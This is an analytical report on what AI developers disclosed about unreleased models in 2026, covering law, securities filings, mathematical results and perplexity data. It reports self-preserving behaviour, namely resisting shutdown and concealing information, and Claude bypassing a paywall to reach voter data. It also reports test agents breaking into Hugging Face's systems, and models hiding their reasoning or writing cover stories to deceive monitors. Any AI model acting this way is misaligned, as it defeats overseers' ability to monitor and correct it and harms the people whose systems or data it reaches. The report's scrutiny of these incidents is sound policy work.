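Existing contracts give companies a lot of power over what evaluators publish. One contract seen by Reuters can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly demand this of firms they work with, but those firms, unlike evaluators, aren't usually expected to warn the public. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, pointed out that evaluators know their access could end. An evaluator who depends on a company for future work may soften a report without being asked.

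Some evaluators have been critical anyway. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR and Redwood Research also stood by their report on the attack on Hugging Face after OpenAI's redactions, though they admitted that fear of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote it. In September more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. No law in the United States or Europe gives evaluators all three.

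### What the law makes companies disclose

| Rule | What the public must get | What officials must get | In force from | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model the developer deploys | Serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | January 2026 | Trade secrets and security details, which the developer may redact |
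| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | January 2027 | Much the same |
| European Union, AI Act | A summary of the training data and a copyright policy | A technical file on request. For the most powerful models, also notice that the model exists and reports of serious incidents | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Trade secrets, which officials must keep confidential |
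| White House accord | Nothing legally enforceable | Nothing legally enforceable | September 2026 | Whatever the company chooses |

California's SB 53 covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a *framework* explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model will escape its developer's control.

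A developer may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full version for five years. This is a good compromise because the public can see that something is missing and an investigator can later check the developer's reason for removing it. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

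The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which works out to about $1 million every 16 minutes. For a large developer, the publicity is a bigger threat than the fine.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on any investigation. The statute doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, or one who helps train a model but isn't responsible for its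 safety. Other California laws protect a wider group of workers, mainly when they report something illegal.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations that brought it close to California's law. The act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days California allows. A new office in the state's financial regulator will supervise developers. The same companies will have to comply in both states, so they will probably write one framework and send it to both.

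The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it is based. The published summary of training data gives only an outline, partly to protect trade secrets, but the AI Office can demand much more (described in the section on kinds of disclosure). A developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, or of learning that it will. Of all these laws, this requirement comes closest to providing early warning of a new model, because a developer knows before training ends how much computing power it has reserved.

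In September 2026, Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but Reuters reports that the accord doesn't specify how evaluators should do their work. A company that signed could keep the right to approve every evaluation report and still argue that it had honored the accord.

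### What Anthropic must tell its investors

Securities law protects investors, whose interests differ from the public's. A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must first file a registration statement (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC lets companies submit a draft privately if they publish the filing at least 15 days before they start presenting the shares to investors. Anthropic submitted its draft in June 2026, according to Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026), and published its S-1 on 26 October. It planned to start presenting to investors about two weeks later and to list on the Nasdaq stock exchange in mid-November.

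The 400-page filing contains facts that no AI law had required Anthropic to publish. For example, it shows that the company spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier. Anthropic had met none of the nine indicators on computing power in the 2025 transparency index. The new figure covers the whole company, so a competitor still can't work out what any one model cost.

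IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that about 94 pages of the filing describe risks. Anthropic told investors that its models may act in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", and that the damage from a catastrophe could be too large to insure. NDTV's *Anthropic Unveils Blockbuster IPO Plan As First-Half Losses Hit $80 Billion* (2026) quotes a passage on "self-preserving behaviours", such as attempts to resist shutdown or conceal information. The same day, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had got around a paywall to reach voter data in the state of Georgia. Anthropic also expects AI that surpasses top human experts to be widely available "within a few years". That forecast is about the field, so investors can't learn from it how close Anthropic's own unreleased models are.

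Anthropic has good legal reasons to be this frank about dangers. Investors can sue over a registration statement that omits an important fact the rules require, or one needed to keep the rest from being misleading, and a clear warning is a strong defence. Companies can also be sued for presenting a problem as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. It kept the flaw secret for about seven months, while its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. Shareholders sued after the Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw, and in 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million.

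A listed American company must publish financial reports every quarter and announce certain events, such as a merger or the departure of its chief executive, within four business days. Training a powerful model isn't one of those events, and companies have no general duty to reveal everything that would interest investors. The Supreme Court held in 2024, in a case about the infrastructure company Macquarie, that under the main anti-fraud rule investors can sue over silence only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A company may also remove trade secrets that aren't important to investors from the contracts it files.

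The law is also better at forcing companies to disclose bad news than good news. If Anthropic hid a serious accident, people who bought its shares at too high a price could sue for their losses. Buyers would have no such losses if it hid a brilliant model, because they would have paid too little. People who sold too early might have a claim, but they would need to show that the company had misled them. Executives who know about the model can't trade the company's shares until the news is public, if it is important enough to move the share price.

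SEC rules also bar companies from using contracts to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements did this, partly by making staff give up their right to a reward. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. The rules also apply to private companies, as OpenAI was then.

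### A much stronger model that never leaves the building

Suppose a Nasdaq-listed Californian company finishes training a model on 1 February 2027. The model is far better than anything on sale. The company uses it to write code and plan experiments but does not offer it to anyone outside.

California's requirement for a public report on the model doesn't apply, since the company has not deployed it. By about the end of April, the state's Office of Emergency Services should receive a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. That summary is the most reliable way for an outsider to learn something about the model, but the public would not see it. It also concerns risk, so if the company concluded that the risk was low, it could say so without giving any test scores.

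Even this duty has a gap, because a method that produces a better model with a tenth of the computing power might keep the new model below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Rivals and governments would still badly want to know about such a breakthrough.

New York officials would hear about the model if it caused a safety incident that the law covers. In Europe, the company would have to notify the Commission if it planned to sell the model there. If the company intended to keep the model for itself, it could argue that the Act doesn't apply, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research and development before they go on the market. That argument is weaker if the company's paid services depend on the model's work.

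Investors would get a quarterly report by mid-May. It would include the cost of training the model, but only as part of a total of several billion dollars. The company would have to avoid claiming that its public model was its best, but it could leave the subject out. If it expected the new model to change its revenue substantially, it might have to discuss that in general terms as a known trend.

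An embedded evaluator would probably see the model but could reveal it only if the contract allowed. Most employees could not describe it without breaking their confidentiality agreements. A safety employee could go to California's attorney general, but only with reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger, and the existence of a very capable model does not by itself meet either condition.

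The public is therefore most likely to learn of the model from a leak or a company announcement. But SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, so if the company has promised there to report publicly on internal models, breaking that promise violates the law. The company can still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and anyone who noticed the change might wonder what had prompted it.

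## What companies disclosed about unreleased models in 2026

The public learned about unreleased models in 2026 through announcements and leaks. OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results produced by a model that outsiders could not use. An Anthropic mathematician published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. In late November, more than two dozen people described internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic to a reporter.

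### The argument against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, made the case against secrecy in April 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He was writing about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which he defined as a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. His argument goes roughly like this:

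1. A company that trains AGI can probably keep it secret for months. Kokotajlo guessed that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it.
2. The company's leaders will want to keep the secret for longer, because they fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a shutdown.
3. While the secret lasts, they will use the system to automate their research and build stronger ones.
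4. Only a few dozen people will therefore check whether the systems have the goals their developers intended, and a similarly small group will decide which warnings to act on.
5. Some faults conceal themselves, because a system with the wrong goals may try to stop its developers from noticing. Once the systems are more capable than the people checking them, a single fault of this kind could be catastrophic.

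Kokotajlo thought the most likely outcome was that a small group of executives and officials would wrongly believe their systems were safe. If the systems did turn out to be safe, the group would still have enough power to take over the government, and he expected even well-meaning people to be tempted to abuse that power.

He didn't think confiding in officials would solve the problem. He expected a company to want the president on its side, since a president who already knew the secret would see a whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would then hesitate to consult many outside experts, because any of them might leak. If he is right, laws that send reports to officials but keep them from the public are a poor substitute for publication.

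Kokotajlo had once believed, as Bostrom did, that openness close to AGI would tighten the race. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could and that China's government would find out anyway. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He wanted developers to tell the public what their best systems could do, while still keeping the weights away from terrorists. A company might promise to publish its internal test results once a model passed a certain score, to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it used internally, and to let its employees criticise its safety arguments in public. He said he was not confident in any particular set of rules.

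The main objection is that all this would help rivals. Test results can show which line of research is working and help a competitor raise money to pursue it. A competitor with access to a model can also train its own model on the answers. The example of Soviet spying doesn't really answer this objection, since one American company probably knows far less about another's secrets than Moscow knew about the bomb. Google's first AI chip also counts against Kokotajlo's argument, because Intel seems to have reacted to little more than the news that the chip existed. But Intel had much more room to speed up in 2016 than OpenAI's and Anthropic's competitors had in 2026.

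People in the industry also hear a lot from colleagues and investors, so secrecy may keep more from lawmakers and the public than from competitors. Kokotajlo's case is therefore fairly strong for disclosing test results, which contain little that a rival can copy, but weaker for giving thousands of people access to the model itself.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Later that month it said an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but did not name them. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, some mathematicians complained that they could hardly check such claims without the proofs.

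OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 6 October, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from the same model as the Navier–Stokes claim, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

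OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, which lets readers estimate its success rate. If each of the 372 families of results settled one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. This estimate is rough because families and problems don't match exactly, and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant.

Its figure for computing power is less useful. The average published result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a unit that only OpenAI can convert into arithmetic operations. If the model spent as long on every problem it attempted, the evaluation took about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each family.

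OpenAI had consulted a panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The panel urged AI companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and to avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI followed only part of this advice. It withheld the model's name and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the prompts and computing used on individual problems. It summarised the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

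Outsiders can check the mathematics without any of this. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. The title gives 719 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, after someone found a sign error in a proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Readers can reasonably expect more mistakes among the results that no computer has checked. Lean also can't be used to determine whether a result is new or important. Engadget wrote that the panel had confirmed the results, but International Business Times reported that the panel had not endorsed them, and the panel itself called the release the start of a process.

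OpenAI's account of how the model found the proofs is harder to check than the proofs themselves. The company told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. His caution is reasonable, because a correct proof doesn't show how many attempts the model needed. Meta had recently made a smaller claim, that Muse Spark had helped mathematicians solve five open problems. That work was done in an ordinary chat window, so other Muse Spark users can try the same thing.

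The missing prompts matter even more for the Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI took up the problem after hearing that rival researchers were close to a solution, and reportedly spent millions of dollars and used 10,000 agents on it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, had been working on it together using OpenAI's Codex and Claude. Buckmaster said OpenAI had reached its answer by the same route, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Some people accused OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, but the company strongly denies this. A full record of what it gave the agents would help settle the dispute.

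### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that, apart from the negative even numbers, all the points where the zeta function equals zero have a real part of exactly 1/2. If it is proved, mathematicians will know much more about how the prime numbers are distributed.

Alpöge found his proof late on Sunday, 15 November. Anthropic was about to sell its shares to the public, so he messaged its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about "my ability to announce", according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). The shares began trading on Thursday, and on Friday Alpöge posted a four-page note on his own website, along with about 17 million lines of Lean code.

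Two organisations that develop Lean and its main library of mathematics certified the proof the next day. They had to check that the code contained no false step and that the statement it proved was the actual Riemann hypothesis, not just a similar one. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent programs accepted the proof, and that two of them have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. According to iXBT, all 175,187 modules of the code had passed by 22 November, although some additional checks were still running.

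Few disclosures by an AI company's staff have had such thorough checks. The certificate covers the mathematics, however, and nothing else about the work:

- Alpöge's announcement did not name the version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Later reports describe it only as an internal or "research" version.
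- Nobody outside can tell how much of the work was Claude's. Alpöge said that he had steered it towards a promising approach, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".
- A single proof doesn't show how often the model would succeed on problems of this difficulty. OpenAI gave a number of attempts for its 372 families, which makes its release more informative on this point.

Even the argument is public only in a limited sense. The Lean code is complete, but people can't learn much from 17 million lines of it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that he did not yet understand why the result was true. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human fully did, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award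 its $1 million prize for a proof that relied so heavily on AI.

Anthropic said in August that it was working on the problem with Claude but did not expect its current methods to lead to a proof. Three months later, one of its employees had a proof. The model may have improved or Alpöge may have changed the method, and outsiders can't tell which. Either way, the August statement is evidence that the company did not foresee the result. Kokotajlo's proposals rely on companies reporting what their models can do, which they can't do for abilities they haven't discovered.

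The five-day delay is also awkward because Anthropic raised about $81 billion from investors during it. According to ETV Bharat, Alpöge suggested that he had waited for the share launch. The delay probably harmed nobody who bought shares, since the news was good for the company. Companies also tend to avoid dramatic announcements while selling shares, for legal reasons, so the delay is weak evidence of a wish to conceal the news. But Anthropic did not take part in the announcement or answer the Associated Press's questions. It deserves some credit for openness because it let an employee publish, though less than if the company itself had described the model.

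### What employees told Axios

Mills published her Axios report four days after Alpöge's announcement. Her sources said many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. The models had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

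The sources' most alarming claim is that the most advanced models sometimes entirely hid the written reasoning that researchers read to catch dangerous behaviour, or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy whoever was monitoring them. If true, this would be a self-concealing fault of the kind Kokotajlo described. The published report gives no example of a cover story, no figure for how often models wrote them, and no test score to show what "far more powerful" means.

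Two dozen sources is a large number for a story of this kind, and they would want to stay anonymous because confidentiality agreements bind most AI employees. But the sources may not all be independent, since several could have heard about the same few tests. Worried people are also more likely than others to call a reporter. The mathematical results support the claim that the unreleased models are much stronger, but they are not evidence that the models are hard to control.

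An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic publicly agrees with Kokotajlo about the dangers of internal use. If the companies kept their best models for themselves, they would create the arrangement he warned about, except that the public would know about it.

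### OpenAI's figures on training progress

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which appeared two days before the Axios story, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published years of measurements of how well the company's models predict text. Developers usually treat such measurements as a trade secret.

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. For each token in a passage it has not seen before, it assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. *Log-perplexity* is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all *N* tokens:

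log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the correct tokens in a three-token passage. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, the log-perplexity, is about 1.03. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a confident mistake raises it a lot.

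This table shows the levels that Pachocki described. The two middle columns follow from his figures if he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What appeared, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
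| Later models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model at the turn in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2 | About 50% | Unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year. The Free Press Journal reported that answers began arriving one after another in a single chat thread after OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expected further surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, but said OpenAI did not know what they would be and might not be testing for them.

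The graph also shows progress in models that OpenAI had not released. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the graph shows little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but a huge improvement by GPT-6.2 and a further gap between that and the next internal model. OpenAI attributed the steep progress of 2026 mainly to its long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to AI doing the research. But Pachocki thought that AI could bring a rush of basic advances in training as soon as 2027.

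OpenAI's chief scientist published the figures to support a proposal that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross them until they have better ways to monitor their models. He did not set the first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also did not say what the developers would have to achieve or who would verify it.

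Pachocki wrote that publishing the numbers "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". That is probably true. The numbers don't explain how OpenAI made its progress, but they show rivals that better prediction is producing gains again after three flat years, which might persuade them to invest more in it. Critics of Kokotajlo's proposals worry about this kind of help to competitors. OpenAI may also have benefited, since the graph presents it as far ahead and appeared two days after Alpöge's announcement. Even so, this is better evidence of a safety motive than most of OpenAI's earlier disclosures, because the company could easily have kept the numbers private.

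#### What the numbers can't show

OpenAI measured its models on part of its private code. This was sensible because its researchers rely most on these figures, but nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. Pachocki admitted that code is a poor test of the general ability of older models such as GPT-2.

Results also depend on how a developer cuts text into tokens. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and a model scores 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If a newer model cuts the same file into 900 longer tokens and predicts it equally well, the total is still 910, but the score per token rises to 1.01 and the newer model looks worse. OpenAI changed how it cuts text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this, in which case the change could account for part of the flat stretch. The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the shape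 of the curve came from how OpenAI measured it, but Mowshowitz doubts that it did.

Perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains after this first stage of training. Step-by-step reasoning made models far more capable between 2023 and 2025 without lowering their perplexity. A limit based only on perplexity would have allowed all of that progress.

Some text is unpredictable, so the score has a floor, and nobody knows what it is either. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki's warning that small gains will mean larger leaps as models approach this floor. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of a model's avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove about a sixth. A company therefore can't tell from the score alone how big its latest advance is. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky added that nobody had predicted which abilities would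 appear at which score.

#### The response, and what rivals have published

Sam Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed it and hoped other companies would do the same, and Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. But researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief said that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Both objections are correct, but a company could still publish its own trend, which would at least show whether its progress was speeding up.

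Neither Anthropic nor Google had published such figures. The Hindustan Times reported that no other developer's figures were available, and on 30 November Mowshowitz was still calling on both companies to publish theirs. He said Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do but has not named a specific measure to use instead. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspected that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contained the company's perplexity scores, though he had no inside information.

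Anthropic's closest disclosure is its set of August test scores for Model 2. They mean more to an ordinary reader than a log-perplexity of 0.76, but they describe one model at one moment. Google has published how efficiently its chips ran while training Gemini 2.5, but readers can learn almost nothing from that about how good its next model is.

### How quickly bad news came out

Mills notes that unreleased models also caused some of the industry's most serious accidents, including the July attack on Hugging Face. In that attack, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The table compares this case with other disclosures from 2026.

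| What happened | When | When the company knew | When the public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, of the attack itself | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's filters against biological weapons failed on contractors' platforms | May 2025 to April 2026 | April | 14 August | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's model solved a large group of open problems | By September | Not disclosed | September, with proofs on 6 October | OpenAI |
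| Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis | 15 November | 15 November, if Amodei read the message | 20 November | Alpöge |

OpenAI could not have warned Hugging Face in time, because it learned that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published the first detailed accounts on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

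Kokotajlo mostly feared that leaders would hide what they knew. In this case the leaders did not know, even though the agents were running on their own company's systems. Better monitoring might have shortened that week, but a rule requiring prompt disclosure would not have.

Where the dates are known, the good news in the table came out faster than the bad. Anthropic took about four months to disclose the faulty filters, while Alpöge took five days. But four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and investigating an accident takes longer than posting a proof, especially one a computer can check.

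Hugging Face could announce the break-in because it was the victim. When a model misleads its developer's own testers, as Mills's sources described, no outside victim can report it, so the first disclosure has to come from the developer or its staff.

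## Does a company's past openness predict what it will do near a breakthrough?

People who follow AI often treat a company's papers, downloadable models and safety reports as a sign of how it would behave if it made a major advance. This inference depends on four premises:

1. Openness is a lasting trait of a company.
2. The company's record concerns the same kind of disclosure that will matter near a breakthrough.
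3. Its incentives near a breakthrough will resemble those it had while it was building the record.
4. The company with the open record is the one that makes the breakthrough.

If all four are true, the public should hear of the breakthrough fairly soon. If any is false, the company may still disclose it, but its past openness is no longer a good reason to expect that.

The best support for the argument comes from the people a company hires. Scott Stern found that biologists accept lower pay for jobs that are more scientific, so a company that lets its staff publish will attract people who care about publishing and are likely to resist new restrictions. Yann LeCun reportedly considered stepping down when Meta tightened its review of papers in 2025. But once the people who care most have left, the remaining staff will object less. LeCun left Meta that November, and several of the scientists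 behind Google's reputation for openness left or changed jobs in 2026.

A company with a good reputation may also find hiring harder and lose some goodwill among researchers if it becomes secretive. However, outsiders can only punish secrecy they know about, so a company that successfully hides an advance keeps its reputation.

Public commitments help most in predicting conduct when they are specific. OpenAI's 2018 charter said safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing, which left the company free to withhold almost anything. A promise in a safety framework that California's SB 53 makes binding is better evidence of what a company will do than a general statement of values.

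### Whether openness lasts

Six companies appear in all three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. If openness is a lasting trait, the companies that ranked high in 2023 should have ranked high in 2025 too. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. It is +1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* companies, with *d* the difference between a company's two ranks, the formula is:

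ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

| Company | Rank in 2023 | Rank in 2025 | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1 | 6 | −5 | 25 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| Google | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Amazon | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | | | 58 |

The coefficient is 1 − (6 × 58)/(6 × 35), or −0.66. On this measure, the companies that had been more open tended to end up less open than the rest. Wan and colleagues also note that Meta and OpenAI went from first and second in this group to last and second-to-last.

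This is weak evidence, mainly because there are only six companies. Six companies can be ranked in 720 orders, and 63 of those would give a coefficient of −0.66 or lower, so two unrelated rankings would produce a result this negative about 9% of the time. Some of the 2025 scores are also close, with only 11 points between Anthropic in second place and OpenAI in fifth. The companies' replies to their draft scores raised the average by nearly 10 points that year.

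The researchers also kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged in 2025, so part of the reversal may come from the new questions. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same questions, and the correlation between those two is +0.26. AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first between them with the same model, because the researchers had begun asking companies to write their own reports. Without AI21 Labs, the correlation for 2023 and 2024 rises to +0.70, and the one for 2023 and 2025 changes only slightly, to −0.70. The ranking of the other five companies was fairly stable over about half a year, but not over two years. The stability is partly due to Bommasani and colleagues scoring Meta and OpenAI on the same models in both 2023 and 2024.

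A company may also have scored low in 2023 only because nobody had asked it for the information. When the researchers requested reports in 2024, every company that was scored in both years published something new.

Changes within a single company are better evidence, because they don't depend on a questionnaire's wording. In 2023, Google told its researchers to hold back papers, and in 2026 Meta closed its best model after three years of releasing weights. Both companies kept the same chief executive throughout. Openness may last several years or end within months.

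### The kind of disclosure, the incentives and the company

IBM is the best test of whether openness about one kind of information predicts openness about another. Nothing in its technical papers suggested that it would withhold Deep Blue's logs during the chess match, or a list of Watson's unsafe cancer recommendations while hospitals were buying the product.

IBM has done better on this point more recently. It has published a risk evaluation of its Granite model that outsiders can repeat, and Granite's weights are public, so customers can look for faults themselves, which hospitals could not do with Watson. IBM may have become more candid, but it is also much less able to hide a fault in a model that anyone can download.

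Google became less open when its incentives changed. It published the Transformer freely in 2017 but restricted its papers in 2023, after OpenAI had built ChatGPT on that design. Many of the same people still worked there, including Jeff Dean, who told staff about the restrictions.

The earlier invented example of a firm deciding whether to publish can show how well past openness predicts conduct near a breakthrough. That firm gained $30 million by publishing, and stayed silent whenever its lead was worth more than $5 million a month. Suppose another firm gains $60 million by publishing, because its scientists care more about publishing and it has a reputation to protect. It will stay silent only if its lead is worth more than $10 million a month.

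| Monthly value of the lead | Firm that gains $30 million by publishing | Firm that gains $60 million by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Publishes | Publishes |
| $7 million | Stays silent | Publishes |
| $50 million | Stays silent | Stays silent |

The more open firm does differ from the other, and its record helps an outsider predict what it will do with a lead worth $7 million a month. At $50 million a month, both firms stay silent, so the record doesn't help. Breakthroughs are by definition large advances, so most of them probably belong in the bottom row. A company could still publish in that case if it gained much more from openness than either of these firms does, or if it cared about something besides profit.

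The last premise is that the open company will be the one to make the breakthrough. IBM most clearly challenges this premise, because Granite was almost certainly far behind the leading models. The three highest scorers in 2025 (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) averaged 78, and none was a likely source of the next major advance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were much more likely sources, but their scores were too close together to indicate much about which would be most open.

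The connection may also run the other way: being close to a breakthrough could make a company secretive, because it has more to protect. In that case, observers trying to predict which companies will disclose a breakthrough would find the best records of openness among the companies least likely to make one.

### OpenAI's disclosure in November 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well its models predict text. Few people would have expected this from its record, because in the 2025 index it met none of the indicators on computing power or on basic facts about its model.

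Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the released models among the 13 that OpenAI had plotted, so their result does not depend on OpenAI's unreleased model. Log-perplexity, the measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall of 0.15, the difference between GPT-4 and the model that began solving open mathematical problems, would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new one.

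This probably counts as news of a breakthrough, since a rival that learned of the acceleration might well change its plans. The fitted lines meet in February 2026, about nine months before OpenAI published the figures. The true delay was probably shorter, because nobody could have recognised a new trend from the first model or two.

The index would have misled anyone using it to predict which company would publish such figures. Wan and colleagues found that in 2025 Anthropic met all but two of the indicators that OpenAI met, and several that OpenAI did not. The two exceptions covered rewards for reporting faults and how long the company keeps users' data. Yet OpenAI published its training trend, and Anthropic had not published one by the end of November. Naam explained in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that he used little Anthropic data because the company had not released internal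 figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

The publication is less surprising given the kinds of information OpenAI had been disclosing. The company had become secretive about its methods but still told the public a good deal about capabilities and risks, and the new figures describe results without explaining how OpenAI achieved them. OpenAI had also published something similar in its 2023 report on GPT-4. That report, otherwise known for what it left out, included a graph of how well GPT-4 and smaller models predicted code from the company's own codebase, with computing power shown only as a fraction of what GPT-4 had used.

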